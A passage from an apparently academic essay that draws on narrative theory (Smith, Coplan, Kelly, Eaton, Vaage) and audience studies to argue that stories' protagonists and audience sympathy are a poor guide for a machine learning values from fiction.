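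The protagonist often also holds the viewpoint and wins the audience's sympathy. In *Casablanca*, as Eder describes, close-ups, a flashback and conversations about Rick's inner life bring the audience close to the protagonist, who overcomes his selfishness by the end. The table compares this case with some others. Its last column is a rough judgment about typical audiences, and individual viewers and readers will differ.

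| Character | Plot role | Whose viewpoint? | Does the audience side with the character? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rick in *Casablanca* | Protagonist | Mostly Rick's | Yes |
| The McKennas, first part | Protagonists | Almost entirely theirs | Yes |
| Mrs. Drayton, second part | Antagonist | Sometimes hers | Partly |
| The killer in *Maniac* | Protagonist | The killer's | No |
| Sherlock Holmes | Protagonist | Usually Watson's | Yes |
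| Javert | Antagonist | Sometimes Javert's | Mostly not, though many respect him |
| The shark at the start of *Jaws* | Antagonist | Briefly the shark's, visually | No |

A program could pick the character whose viewpoint a story uses most, call that character the protagonist and treat the protagonist's conduct as approved. This would work if every story were like *Casablanca*. In the Holmes stories, the program would pick Watson, which would do little harm because Watson is a decent man. In *Maniac*, it would pick the killer and treat his conduct as approved.

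### Being the character or watching the character

Viewpoint might still lead to approval more directly. If audiences imagine *being* the character they follow, perhaps they take on the character's values while the story lasts.

Smith approaches this using the philosopher Richard Wollheim's distinction between central and acentral imagining. Central imagining is imagining an experience from the inside. Someone who centrally imagines jumping off a building imagines the view on the way down and the nausea. Acentral imagining is imagining *that* something happens, such as that one jumps, without taking the viewpoint of anyone in the scene.

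The philosopher Noël Carroll thinks that audiences respond to fiction acentrally, through a process he calls assimilation. In the standard example, Charles is watching a film in which a monster called the Green Slime attacks a character. Charles is anxious *for the character*, who is afraid of the Slime. Charles has to understand why the Slime is frightening, but he doesn't have to imagine facing it himself.

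Coplan (2004), in *Empathic Engagement with Narrative Fictions*, sets out Carroll's reasons for doubting that audiences regularly imagine being the characters, before answering them. Carroll reasons that if audiences did this, their feelings ought to match the characters' more often than they do. The audience's emotion often has a different object from the character's. Audiences may also know things the character doesn't, as when the swimmer in *Jaws* is enjoying herself, unaware of the shark. And audiences may not want what the characters want, for example because an unrealistic happy ending would spoil the story.

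Coplan replies that Carroll expects too much of empathy. As she defines it, a person who empathises imagines another's experience from the other's point of view and, as a result, has the same or very similar psychological states, but keeps a clear sense of being a separate person. Suppose a famous philosopher ridicules her friend Joe's paper at a conference. Coplan can share Joe's humiliation and anger in imagination and also pity him, which Joe isn't doing. A difference between the audience's feelings and the character's therefore doesn't rule out empathy, because the audience can share the character's feelings and also have its own.

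Giovannelli (2008), in *In and Out*, makes a similar reply. He can identify with the teenager he once was, receiving a first kiss at a party, without hallucinating that he is back there. He also objects that Carroll and the philosopher Matthew Kieran treat empathy as a way of finding out what characters feel. They conclude that it is usually redundant because narrators tend to tell us. Kieran's example is Gradgrind in Dickens's *Hard Times*, whose speeches make his views on education clear enough. Giovannelli answers that one can know that somebody is grieving without having any idea what that grief is like. He suggests that readers of *Hard Times* might do better to empathise with the people who have to listen to Gradgrind.

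These replies show that empathy is compatible with Carroll's observations, but not how common empathy is. Coplan cites experiments suggesting that readers follow events from the protagonist's position, but she acknowledges that most of them concern place and time and that the connection with emotion needs more research.

Smith's structure of sympathy is acentral as a whole, but he thinks central imagining can contribute to it. Toward the end of the Hitchcock film, Mrs. Drayton is alone with Hank in an upstairs room when someone pounds on the door. Ben set out from the ground floor and Mr. Drayton from the basement, so Ben should get there first. In Smith's experience, though, most viewers expect Mr. Drayton. One reason is that the plot has prepared them for a confrontation between husband and wife. Another reason is what Smith calls affective mimicry, in which viewers automatically imitate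 the fear in her face and begin to feel it. Mimicry needs little or no knowledge of the context, so viewers can catch a kidnapper's fear without first deciding what they think of her.

The dispute matters less for moral approval than one might expect, because readers keep their own outlook on both accounts. Carroll's observer never adopts the character's outlook, and Coplan's empathiser shares it only in imagination, so she can feel a character's desire while wanting something different. If Coplan is right, readers can be completely absorbed in a protagonist's viewpoint and still condemn what the protagonist does.

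### Understanding without approving

Understanding a character's mind means knowing what the character believes, wants and feels. Approving of the character's conduct takes a further judgment. Coplan quotes the philosopher Peter Goldie's point that one can empathise with someone who has committed a terrible crime and yet feel no sympathy, because the punishment is deserved. Giovannelli (2009), in *In Sympathy with Narrative Characters*, adds that a sadist may enjoy a victim's pain all the more for being able to imagine it. Knowing a character's mind can also lower our opinion of the character. Most readers think less of a man who gives generously to the poor when they learn that he does it to humiliate his brother.

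Sympathy is closer to approval than empathy is, but philosophers disagree about what it involves. For Coplan, it means caring about another person's well-being, with or without sharing the person's experience. Giovannelli argues that sympathy in the full sense requires empathy as well as concern. An apparent counterexample is a scene in Fellini's *La Dolce Vita* in which a woman is on her way home, unaware that her husband has killed their children and himself. Viewers already pity her, though she isn't grieving yet. Giovannelli replies that they are imagining what she is about to feel.

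His account of concern explains why we can sympathize with people we approve of very little. He argues that being concerned for someone means adopting, in imagination, only that person's relevant goals. We can be happy for a villain who has escaped from jail because we briefly share the wish to be free, without sharing the villain's view that other people's lives are worth little or nothing.

Giovannelli's most extreme case is Heinrich Himmler, as the philosopher Jonathan Bennett described him. In Bennett's account, Himmler had sympathetic feelings for the Jews he was helping to exterminate, but continued anyway. Giovannelli explains this by arguing that sympathy requires only a desire *that* something happen, not a desire *to* do something about it.

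This makes audiences' sympathy a poor guide for a machine that acts. Viewers can be glad that a villain has escaped without helping a real prisoner escape, and they may well want the police to catch him in the next scene, but an agent rewarded for acting like the villain would learn to escape.

### What a text makes easy to measure

A program can measure some of these things fairly directly. It can count how often a novel mentions a character, provided it recognizes different names for the same person, such as Madeleine and Valjean in *Les Misérables*. In *Character Constellations as Social and Aesthetic Systems*, Eder names screen time and narrative focus among the factors that make characters major or minor, and prose has rough equivalents. Suppose a novel has 50 scenes and reports 200 thoughts. If one character is present in 40 scenes and has 150 of the thoughts, the program could put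 spatial attachment at 80 percent and subjective access at 75 percent. Access is in some ways easier to measure in books than in films because, as Eder notes, literature usually describes characters' inner lives directly in words. Counting verbs such as "thought", "hoped" and "remembered" would give a first estimate of access.

The estimate would contain mistakes. Niederhoff warns that a sentence saying Mary sees John isn't necessarily told from Mary's viewpoint, and novelists often convey thoughts without a verb of thinking. But researchers can check a sample of passages by hand and correct the program. Plot role is harder to estimate, because antagonists get plenty of attention too. The program would have to work out what each character wants and who is trying to stop them, though most of the evidence for that is in the text.

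Much of the evidence for allegiance comes from how the audience responds. In *Affective Involvement with Characters*, Eder explains that people judge characters partly by shared values, especially moral ones, but also by their own desires and the concerns of their group, so their reactions may converge or diverge. Researchers can ask readers whose side they are on, but the answers will depend on which readers they ask. A retired police officer and a former prisoner could agree on everything that happens in *Les Misérables* and still disagree about Javert, even though the counts of mentions, scenes and thoughts would be the same for both.

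## Protagonists who do wrong

Riedl thinks that antiheroes are too rare to mislead a machine that learns from a whole culture's stories. Conventional films may be a bigger problem for his argument than the obvious counterexamples, gangster series such as *The Sopranos*. Conventional films are far more common, and their heroes often spend most of the plot behaving in ways that the film presents as wrong.

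### The flawed hero who improves

Many films have a character arc, a change in the protagonist over the course of the plot. In *Rethinking the character arc*, Kelly (2016) describes this change as almost obligatory in Hollywood since the 1960s, even in genres that once did without it. In Steven Spielberg's 2005 remake of *War of the Worlds*, for example, Tom Cruise's character has to survive an alien invasion and become a better father. Kelly, a director who teaches at UCLA, recalls that when he was trying to finance a script, three producers told him he would never attract a well-known actress unless the lead had a more pronounced arc.

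Kelly concentrates on protagonists who have serious flaws but are capable of improving. He finds that films build them from six elements.

| Element | What it means | Rick in *Casablanca* |
|---|---|---|
| Two minds | The protagonist has competing impulses | He is drawn to helping others but claims to stick his neck out for nobody |
| Negative behavior pattern | The protagonist keeps acting on the worse impulse | He assists in a man's arrest and repeatedly refuses to give up the letters of transit |
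| Positive behavior pattern | The protagonist also acts on the better one | He lets a destitute young couple win at roulette |
| False belief | A mistake keeps the bad behavior going | He thinks Ilsa jilted him in Paris |
| Normal world | The values that prevail at the start | Most people look out for themselves, like Captain Renault |
| Possible world | The values that ought to prevail | The Resistance, represented by Victor Laszlo |

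Kelly's main example is *The Apartment* (1960). C. C. Baxter, an accountant at a huge insurance company, lends his apartment to his bosses for their affairs because he wants a promotion. In the film's normal world, people without money and status are nobodies, and a colleague who has been at the company twice as long as Baxter hasn't been promoted because he doesn't play along. Baxter's false belief is that rising in the company will make him happy. He isn't a bad man, though. He works hard, apologizes to the neighbors for the noise, and is in love with Fran Kubelik, who operates the elevator. He doesn't know that she is having an affair with the big boss, Mr. Sheldrake.

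About an hour into the film, Baxter finds Fran unconscious in his bed after a suicide attempt. His neighbor, Dr. Dreyfuss, helps him save her, and Baxter looks after her while she recovers. He still doesn't break with Sheldrake. He persuades the doctor not to tell the police and phones Sheldrake, who won't visit her. Baxter is disappointed but promises to keep supporting him. Kelly explains such scenes as a delaying tactic, in which the film brings the protagonist close to changing and then has him pull back. Sheldrake gives Baxter his big promotion, and Baxter is miserable. When Sheldrake asks for the key again to take Fran to the apartment on New Year's Eve, Baxter finally refuses and quits. Fran hears about it and leaves Sheldrake for Baxter.

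The film clearly presents the refusal as right, but the refusal comes near the end. Suppose a program picked out 20 things Baxter does for or against his bosses, and 18 were favors (the numbers are invented). A reward for acting like the protagonist would then mostly teach toadying. Quixote would do no better, even though it tracks the order of events, because an agent in its tree of plots could earn points for refusing the key only after working through the earlier events, which include lending it.

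Kelly finds the same pattern in *Jaws*, whose police chief gives in to officials who want the beaches open, and in *About a Boy*, whose hero avoids commitments and thinks this will keep him from being unhappy. In later work he adds *Wild* (2014), about a woman who goes on a long hike after her life falls apart. Kelly chose these few films himself, and he acknowledges that the pattern needs testing against many more. But if the pattern is even fairly common, antiheroes are the wrong thing to count, because the protagonists who behave badly in these films are good people.

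Their failings are mild compared with murder, but they may matter more for a machine, because people are more likely to ask a household robot to cover up for them, as Baxter does for Sheldrake, than to kill someone.

### The moral centre

Viewers can't see that Baxter falls short unless the film gives them something better to compare him with. It does this through Dr. Dreyfuss, who tells him to be a mensch (a decent human being). Smith, in *Human, all too human*, observes that ordinary protagonists often have a moral mentor like this, as Rick has Laszlo. These mentors are the moral centre of their stories but only supporting characters.

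Kelly (2023), in *Character Change in Mainstream Movies*, uses this to argue against the view, held by Carroll and by Smith in his earlier work, that allegiance rests on a general moral assessment of a character. Kelly reasons that if viewers sided with Baxter because they morally approved of him, his improvement would be meaningless. Kelly thinks viewers side with characters for several reasons. An important one for flawed protagonists is concern, because all the protagonists he examines suffer prolonged distress. A defender of the older view could answer that viewers approve of Baxter's character on the whole and disapprove only of what he does. This may well rescue the theory, but a machine that copies what Baxter does would still copy the behavior viewers disapprove of.

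Kelly and Cumming (2022), in *Structures of Morality and Allegiance in the Character Arc Story*, make a different objection. They concede that the older view can deal with gangsters and other reprehensible characters, and that it can even allow non-moral factors to influence viewers' moral assessments. But it also requires that the characters viewers favor most are the ones with the highest moral standing. In a character-arc story, the moral centre has the highest standing, yet viewers may barely care what happens to that character. Applied to *The Apartment*, the argument gives roughly these rankings:

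| Rank | By moral standing | By how much viewers care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dr. Dreyfuss | Baxter and Fran |
| 2 | Baxter and Fran | Dr. Dreyfuss |
| 3 | Sheldrake | Sheldrake |

Few viewers leave the film wondering what will happen to Dr. Dreyfuss. *Casablanca* is a less clear example, since viewers do want Laszlo to escape, but it is still about whether Rick will help him. Kelly and Cumming conclude that theorists should allow a story's moral ranking of its characters to differ from its ranking of allegiances.

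This counts against the comparative reading of Riedl's conclusion, that audiences approve of protagonists' conduct more than other characters'. A machine that learned from *The Apartment* would do better to copy the neighbor than the hero. But it couldn't copy supporting characters in general, because Sheldrake and the other bosses are supporting characters too.

A learner couldn't reliably identify the moral centre by looking at who prospers, either. Smith finds decent people in the antihero series, such as Kim and Nacho in *Better Call Saul*, but notes that they tend to be powerless and peripheral, and often die at the hands of less scrupulous people. A learner that assumed stories punish the wicked could conclude from these series that decency is a mistake.

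### Antiheroes and rough heroes

Gangsters and murderers are harder cases than Baxter because many of them never improve. Critics call them antiheroes but mean different things by the word.

The television scholar Jason Mittell, quoted in Grčki's *From Bad to Worse*, defines an antihero by the audience's response. Viewers mainly follow this character's experiences, but the character's behavior and beliefs leave viewers' moral allegiance ambiguous, conflicted or negative. Vaage's *The Antihero in American Television* also considers conduct. Her antiheroes continually violate moral principles, yet their series encourage viewers to like them. Smith had earlier used "anti-heroes" in nearly the opposite sense, for protagonists whose viewpoint the story follows but who remain unsympathetic, like the killer in *Maniac*.

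The philosopher A. W. Eaton has a separate term, the rough hero, for the worst of these characters. She sets five conditions:

1. The character's vices are grievous.
2. They are integral to the character's personality.
3. The character means to do wrong and feels little or no remorse.
4. The work doesn't ask the audience to forgive the character, or offer misfortune, weakness or ignorance as an excuse.
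5. The character's virtues don't outweigh the vices.

For Eaton, an antihero is a milder character whose flaws are separable from a basically good core. The philosopher Adriana Clavel-Vazquez builds on Eaton's account in *Why Do We Resist Rough Heroines?* (Aesthetics for Birds, 2018). She gives Han Solo from *Star Wars* as an example of an antihero and Walter White, the chemistry teacher turned drug lord in *Breaking Bad*, as an example of a rough hero. Vaage and most television critics would call Walter an antihero.

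Grčki thinks the concept cannot be fixed. He argues that it has no clear moral criteria. If an antihero is anyone who violates moral principles, he objects, somebody has to decide which principles those are, and Shakespeare's villain Iago seems to qualify. If an antihero is anyone who provokes conflicted feelings, then Achilles, Raskolnikov, the murderer in *Crime and Punishment*, and most other complex characters qualify too. He also argues that the examples have too little in common. Eaton's list of rough heroes includes both Michael Corleone, the protagonist of *The Godfather*, and Gus Fring, the main antagonist in *Breaking Bad*, but Grčki argues that viewers respond to them for quite different reasons.

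The point about Iago is hasty, since Vaage is writing about main characters whom viewers like. The point about Gus Fring is better, because it shows that a "rough hero" need not be the protagonist. But Grčki's own scheme also depends on contestable moral judgments. He divides bad characters into villains, whom audiences reject, and tragic figures, with whom they sympathize. He classes Cassie from *Promising Young Woman*, who takes revenge for the rape of a friend, as unequivocally bad, alongside the serial killer of *American Psycho*. Many viewers would disagree. He also can't decide where to put Dexter Morgan, the television serial killer who kills other killers.

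Without settled criteria, nobody can say how rare antiheroes are. To take invented numbers, two of 100 protagonists might meet all five of Eaton's conditions, ten might continually violate moral principles, and 50 might provoke mixed feelings for much of the story. The differences between the definitions could easily be that large. Rick and Baxter might well be among the 50. Riedl's claim that antiheroes are a small minority is plausible on Eaton's definition but doubtful on Mittell's.

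### Why viewers side with Tony Soprano

Theorists have argued most about Tony Soprano, the New Jersey crime boss at the center of *The Sopranos* (1999–2007). Eaton (2012) opens *Robust Immoralism* by admitting that, years after the series ended, she misses Tony, who "feels like an old friend". She then calls him a murderer, a liar, a thief and an extortionist, among other things, and asks why she likes him so much.

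According to Grčki, Carroll answers that Tony is bad in absolute terms but better than the people around him, who are mostly other criminals and corrupt police officers. On this account, viewers still judge morally, as they do when they side with the least bad character in a film noir.

Grčki objects that some morally bad characters are the worst people in their fictional worlds, citing Patrick Bateman in *American Psycho* and Alex in *A Clockwork Orange*. But he later says that audiences don't sympathize with these two. If so, they fit Carroll's theory, which predicts that viewers won't side with the worst person in the story. Decent characters whom viewers like less than the criminal are better counterexamples. Carroll's comparison may explain why viewers prefer Tony to rival gangsters, but it doesn't explain why most prefer him to his psychiatrist, Dr. Melfi, who is plainly a better person.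 In *Breaking Bad*, Walter's wife Skyler behaves better than he does for most of the series, but many viewers detested her. Vaage devotes part of a chapter to that hatred.

To explain this, Smith drew on the eighteenth-century critic G. E. Lessing, who thought that a tragic protagonist must be "one of ourselves", a mixture of virtue and vice. Lessing complained that a play about Richard III had failed as a tragedy because its king was simply a monster, so audiences could neither pity him nor fear a similar fate for themselves. Smith argued that Tony is ordinary enough for viewers to recognize themselves in him. Grčki extended the idea to antagonists such as Fring, who is secretly planning to avenge the murder of the man he loved.

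This explains why viewers can pity Tony, and why they might reject a character with no recognizable human feelings. It explains less well why they want him to win, since most of his victims also mix virtue and vice, and viewers don't root for all of them. Smith has also qualified the comparison. In *Human, all too human*, he says that the antihero series invert classical tragedy as Aristotle saw it. Their protagonists are largely contemptible people with a few redeeming traits, rather than essentially noble people with one fatal flaw. He now emphasizes viewers' ambivalence. They see through the characters' self-justifications, but they also see people who still have a conscience and often try to do the right thing.

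Vaage thinks that both Carroll and Smith, at least in his early work, give moral evaluation the wrong role. She relies on a theory from moral psychology, developed by Jonathan Haidt and Joshua Greene, that people reach moral judgments either by reasoning deliberately from principles or through an immediate gut reaction. Gut reactions can be well informed. Vaage's example is a vegetarian who has read up on industrial meat production and, over time, comes to feel an immediate aversion to eating meat. But gut reactions are also easy to manipulate, and even the order in which people encounter examples can change them.

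Vaage hypothesizes that fiction switches off most of viewers' deliberate reasoning, so viewers of *The Sopranos* rely on reactions that the writers can steer, for example by making a character familiar. Schubart (2018), reviewing Vaage's book, explains that television series build sympathy over such a long time that viewers come to accept conduct they would otherwise object to. The entry on Tony Soprano in *American TV antiheroes* (Miller), a list of series that Vaage recommends, also stresses how familiar he becomes. Viewers spend 86 episodes with Tony and far less time with most of the people he kills.

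An early episode can help compare the explanations. Tony is visiting colleges with his daughter Meadow when he spots a former associate who became an informant, and he strangles him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Morality and 'The Sopranos'* describes how the episode prepares viewers for the murder by first showing that the informant deals drugs under his new identity, and that he tracked Tony and Meadow to their motel and took aim at them before circumstances stopped him from firing. By the time of the murder, Tony seems more like a father protecting his child than like a killer, even though he never knew that they were in danger.

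Carroll can account for part of this, since the episode makes the victim unpleasant. Smith can point to Tony's love for Meadow. Neither explains why the threat to her makes viewers more favorable to Tony, even though it can't have been his reason for killing the man. Anyone who reasoned it through would see that the danger doesn't excuse him. Vaage's theory explains this best, because viewers reacting from the gut can respond to the threat without considering who knew about it. The newspaper's critic reports a "disquieting sense of vindication", which suggests that the critic soon returned to deliberate judgment. That fits Vaage's theory too, since she holds that these series regularly prompt viewers to start reasoning again. But one critic's reaction to one scene can't establish the theory. Its central claim, that people judge the same conduct differently when they take it to be fiction,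 needs to be tested in experiments.

None of these explanations implies that viewers approve of Tony's conduct when they think about it. If Carroll is right, they approve of him only in comparison with other gangsters, which would not make him a sensible model for a machine that could learn from better people. If Smith is right, they feel for him and disapprove. If Vaage is right, they feel something like approval while they watch, but would withdraw much of it on reflection. So even a perfect record of how audiences felt during the strangling would teach a machine something that the same audiences would later reject.

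### Whether the work endorses its hero

Audiences might still misread a work, since it can endorse something its viewers reject. The philosopher Hume remarked in the eighteenth century that authors from Homer to Fénelon praise the same virtues and blame the same vices. This comes close to Riedl's claim that storytellers give their protagonists the values they cherish. But Hume thought some of this agreement came from language, because the word "virtue" implies praise in every language. Two poets can therefore both praise courage and still disagree about whether a massacre was courageous.

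Hume also complained about works that describe vicious conduct without blaming it. He called their protagonists "rough heroes", the phrase Eaton later borrowed. Stinchcombe (2022) separates Hume's claim that audiences can't take an interest in the fortunes of such characters or feel affection for them from his claim that they shouldn't. Television has refuted the first claim fairly thoroughly. Eaton replaces it with a weaker claim, that people are strongly reluctant to sympathize with a morally unappealing protagonist.

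She then rejects Hume's conclusion that rough heroes disfigure a work. She calls her position robust immoralism, and for *The Sopranos* the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The series gives Tony traits that prompt viewers to like and admire him.
2. His vices are grave, and the series doesn't excuse them.
3. It is a moral flaw in a work to encourage people to like and admire such a man.
4. Viewers are strongly disinclined to do so, and overcoming that reluctance takes great artistry. It leaves them in what Eaton calls "a delicious state of irresolvable conflict" with themselves.
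5. The moral flaw is therefore part of what makes the series good.

Moralists, who hold that moral flaws make a work worse as art, have attacked several of these steps. Carroll says one has to consider the whole narrative. If it condemns the immorality it depicts, the depiction isn't immoral, and viewers can learn from it. Berys Gaut, another moralist, argues that a work fails on its own terms when it calls for a response that its subject doesn't merit. McGregor, in *A Critique of the Value Interaction Debate*, finds this puzzling. If a work invites people to enjoy cruelty and they do enjoy it, the work seems to have succeeded on its own terms, even if those terms are bad.

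David Veldran, who was a philosophy student at Princeton when he wrote *Pulling for Moralism*, sides with Eaton over Carroll on *The Sopranos* because he thinks the series does make viewers admire Tony. He denies that this is a moral flaw, since viewers' own moral beliefs may be incomplete and Tony might improve them. Veldran says that he used to pay lip service to family devotion and that Tony made him feel its value. In one of his examples, Tony maims a man who has insulted his daughter. A thoughtful viewer can perhaps learn to value Tony's devotion from this scene without approving of the violence, but a machine rewarded for acting like Tony would also be rewarded for the maiming.

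Others doubt that Eaton has interpreted the series correctly. *Immoral Artistry* credits her with the main compelling account of how a moral flaw might improve a work, but disputes her view through a detailed discussion of *The Sopranos* and *The Wire*. McGregor doubts more generally that works prescribe a single moral response unless they are openly didactic. Saying that Milton's *Paradise Lost* prescribes sympathy for Satan, for example, would oversimplify the poem.

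A machine learning values needs to distinguish between endorsing a person and endorsing what the person does. Much of this dispute concerns whether immorality can improve a work of art, which doesn't matter for that purpose. Eaton's argument is about attitudes toward Tony, and its fourth step works only if viewers still think his crimes are wrong, because somebody who approved of the strangling would feel no conflict about liking him. So even if Eaton is right that *The Sopranos* endorses Tony, it doesn't follow that the series approves of murder, and a machine that concluded this would have misunderstood both the series and Eaton.

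### Imaginative resistance

Viewers probably wouldn't have accepted it if Tony's creators had simply announced that his murders were right. People will accept almost any factual absurdity in a story, but they balk at moral ones. Franzén, in *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance*, gives the example of a narrator who says that Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby, because it was a girl. Readers would accept the narrator's word that Giselda could fly, but when told that she was right to kill the baby, they conclude that the narrator or the author is wrong.

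Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. Kim, Kneer and Stuart's *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance* quotes a definition in which it occurs when an otherwise competent person finds it difficult to imagine something on request, and traces the puzzle back to Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* explains that the author's failure to disapprove is what bothers Hume's reader, and that it takes "a very violent effort" to adopt a different moral outlook. Philosophers disagree about whether readers can't imagine that Giselda was right or simply won't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imagination* calls these cantian and wontian theories. Franzén follows Hume in explaining the refusal by how people feel about the conduct.

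Imaginative resistance supports Riedl less than it first seems to. If readers refuse to accept that an evil act is good, then authors who want an audience have a reason to stay within its morality, and their stories should reflect it. But series about rough heroes don't require anyone to accept a statement like the one about Giselda. Viewers can go on believing that murder is wrong and still like Tony and want him to get away with it. Eaton treats the audience's reluctance as something a skillful writer can overcome, and the popularity of these series suggests that she is right.

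The resistance also seems to depend on the wrongdoer's gender. Clavel-Vazquez argues that audiences side with rough heroes quite easily but resist rough heroines. In *House of Cards*, Frank Underwood murders several people during the first four seasons. His wife Claire is just as ruthless, but she doesn't kill anyone until the fifth, when she poisons her lover. Female protagonists who break moral rules tend to have some feature that makes them more acceptable. The heroine of *Kill Bill* is a mother, for instance, and Lisbeth Salander, from the *Millennium* novels, is a survivor of sexual violence. Clavel-Vazquez thinks audiences resist rough heroines more because people half expect men to break rules, whereas a woman who does so also violates the expectation that she will be tender and accommodating.

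She supports this with examples rather than a count. A commenter on her article suggested that people may be able to imagine rough heroines but not enjoy it. Either way, the audience's sympathy would depend partly on the wrongdoer's sex, so a machine that measured approval by sympathy could learn that poisoning is more acceptable when a man does it.

### Condemned, undecided and attractive

A machine should learn different things from a protagonist's wrongdoing depending on how the work treats it. Some works condemn it, as *Breaking Bad* does on Smith's reading, at least by the end. For most of the series, Walter insists that he is acting for his family. By the final season he has caused his brother-in-law's death, his wife and son have rejected him, and he eventually recognizes what he has become. A machine that understood this would treat Walter as a warning, so it should lose points for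 copying him. But the condemnation builds up over 62 episodes, and a learner trained on separate scenes would get examples of a resourceful man solving one problem after another.

*The Apartment* also presents much of what its protagonist does as wrong, though more gently. It shows Baxter as wrong when he lends the key to his apartment and right when he refuses it. The learner needs to judge each act separately, because a single verdict on Baxter would be wrong about one of them.

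Other works leave open whether the protagonist's conduct is right. The protagonists of *The Americans* are Soviet spies who pose as an ordinary American couple, believe in their cause and lie to their own children about who they are. Smith describes viewers' response to such people as a deep ambivalence that neither sympathy nor revulsion can settle. The appropriate lesson may be that thoughtful people disagree, or there may be no lesson about conduct. A reward for acting like the protagonist would still reinforce imitating the spies, because it can't account for the work leaving the question open.

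The worst case for a learner is a work that makes the vice itself attractive. Vaage describes the pleasure on Dexter's face when he is about to kill a victim he has strapped to a table, in a series that encourages viewers to like him. The series gives a man who enjoys killing the charm, close attention and success that stories usually give to admirable characters. A machine that took these signs for approval would become more confident in the wrong answer as it got better at detecting them.

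People could label works by hand to tell the machine which case applies, but they would have to agree on the labels. Carroll thinks *The Sopranos* teaches a moral lesson, Smith thinks such series cultivate ambivalence, and Eaton thinks this one makes a murderer lovable.

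## What experiments on audiences show

Psychologists can test some of the explanations of Tony Soprano's appeal by asking viewers. Their experiments are mainly meant to explain why people enjoy stories. But they also bear on Riedl's proposal, since they examine whether people side with a character because they approve of the character's conduct, or approve of the conduct because they already side with the character.

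### Approval first or liking first

Affective disposition theory puts approval first. The media psychologist Dolf Zillmann developed it with Joanne Cantor in the 1970s, and Grall (2015), in *Why Do We Like Morally Ambiguous Characters*, quotes Zillmann's description of viewers as "untiring moral monitors". The theory describes a sequence:

1. The viewer sees a character do something.
2. The viewer approves or disapproves of it.
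3. Approval makes the viewer like the character, and disapproval makes the viewer dislike the character.
4. The viewer hopes that liked characters will do well and disliked ones badly.
5. The viewer enjoys the story more if it fulfills these hopes.

In *Moral intuitions*, Eden and Tamborini (2017) tested the first three steps with a story about someone who borrows a car and returns it with either a full or an empty tank. As the theory predicts, the character's behavior affected readers' approval, which predicted how much they liked the character. If audiences generally respond this way, a machine could treat a character's popularity as evidence that people approve of what the character does.

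In 2004, Arthur Raney, a media psychologist at Florida State University, proposed a competing order, in which people who have seen many stories recognize the hero early, expect a hero to behave well, and then interpret the hero's actions accordingly. Janicke and Raney (2015) write in *Exploring the Role of Identification and Moral Disengagement* that "protagonists are judged to be moral because they are protagonists".

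Riedl's argument would be weaker if audiences approved of an act partly because the hero does it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 viewers think a detective was right to break into a suspect's apartment, but only 30 approve when the suspect breaks into the detective's for an equally good reason. The difference of 50 approvals comes from the detective's role. A robot that copies the break-in may not get those approvals, because the people whose home it enters have no reason to see it as the hero.

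Both orders could be partly right. A viewer may start with a favorable impression of the hero and revise it after seeing what the hero does. The size of each effect matters for a machine, as does whether the effect changes people's opinion of the character or of the act.

### Excusing a mountaineer

Raney suggested that viewers protect their liking for a character through moral disengagement, which means excusing or reinterpreting wrongdoing so that it no longer prompts condemnation. He took the concept from the psychologist Albert Bandura. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Enjoyment of Real and Fictional Characters* (Krakowiak and Tsay, 2011) uses torture to illustrate Bandura's list of methods. People can argue that torture served a greater good, give it a milder name or compare it with murder. They can say that the torturers were following orders, or that many people took part. They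 can also play down the harm, or regard the victims as less than human or as having brought it on themselves.

Krakowiak and Tsay had 312 students read a short story about Craig, a climber on Mount Everest. Craig helps a stranded climber, but he has embezzled money, and he and a companion leave another man, Jon, behind. The students then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some of the statements show the range of responses people can have to a character.

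| Response | Statement in the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Liking the character | "I like Craig" |
| Excusing an act | "Embezzling money from a company does not really hurt anyone" |
| Approving of what the character did | "Craig was morally justified in all his actions" |
| Wanting to be like the character | "I admire Craig" comes closest |

Krakowiak and Tsay combined these into two scales. Admiration counted toward liking, while approval and excuses both counted toward moral disengagement. A student who sincerely believed Craig had done nothing wrong would therefore look the same as one making excuses for him.

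The average score for moral disengagement was 2.34, so most students rejected the excuses fairly firmly. But liking averaged 4.11, slightly above the middle of the scale. Many readers seem to have liked Craig, or at least not disliked him, while still condemning what he did. A machine that learned from the liking scores would treat an embezzler as a middling role model, while one that learned from the moral disengagement scores would correctly infer that readers thought he had behaved badly.

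The two scores were related, though, with a standardized coefficient of 0.40, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. A student who scored 0.84 points higher on moral disengagement tended to like Craig about half a point more. Students who liked Craig more also tended to feel better about reading the story, with a coefficient of 0.35.

This doesn't show whether the students liked Craig because they excused him or excused him because they liked him. They answered both sets of questions after reading, and a statistical model can fit either order. The paper gives both orders. In its abstract, moral disengagement connects liking with enjoyment, but in its results, liking connects moral disengagement with enjoyment.

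The experiment also bears on Vaage's hypothesis that people do much less deliberate moral reasoning when they engage with fiction. Krakowiak and Tsay told some students that the story was true and others that it was fiction, and this made no significant difference to how much they excused. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because students who were told the story was true were only moderately convinced of it (4.56 out of 7), and a short story can't make a character as familiar as a long television series makes Tony Soprano.

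### Viewers of *24*

To study familiarity directly, Janicke and Raney recruited 40 people who watched the television series *24* at least once a month and 61 who didn't, and showed all of them a 42-minute summary of the first season. Its hero, Jack Bauer, does several morally questionable things to protect his country and his family. At the end he shoots the main villain, mistakenly thinking the man has killed his daughter.

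The fans enjoyed the summary more (8.00 versus 5.85 on an 11-point scale). They also identified with Bauer somewhat more, scoring 3.21 versus 2.78 out of 5 on statements about being able to put themselves in his position. Their sympathy for him was slightly higher too, but that difference wasn't quite statistically significant.

Participants also rated their agreement with statements such as "I think Jack Bauer behaved morally correctly". Among the fans, each additional point of approval on a five-point scale went with about 0.67 points less enjoyment, with the other measures held constant. On Zillmann's theory, greater approval should have gone with more enjoyment.

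A result like this is closer to the ambivalence that Smith describes than to moral disengagement. Janicke and Raney interpret it as a sign of moral disengagement because Bauer's immorality evidently didn't reduce viewers' enjoyment. But Bandura's term refers to excusing bad conduct, and viewers who had excused Bauer should be fairly willing to agree that he behaved correctly. Enjoying the show while thinking he behaved badly doesn't involve excusing him.

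The results provide no evidence that being a fan changes the relationship between approval and enjoyment. Among nonfans, each additional point of approval went with 0.75 points less enjoyment. This was a slightly larger difference than among fans, but the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant. With seven measures and only 40 fans, the estimates could also look quite different in another sample.

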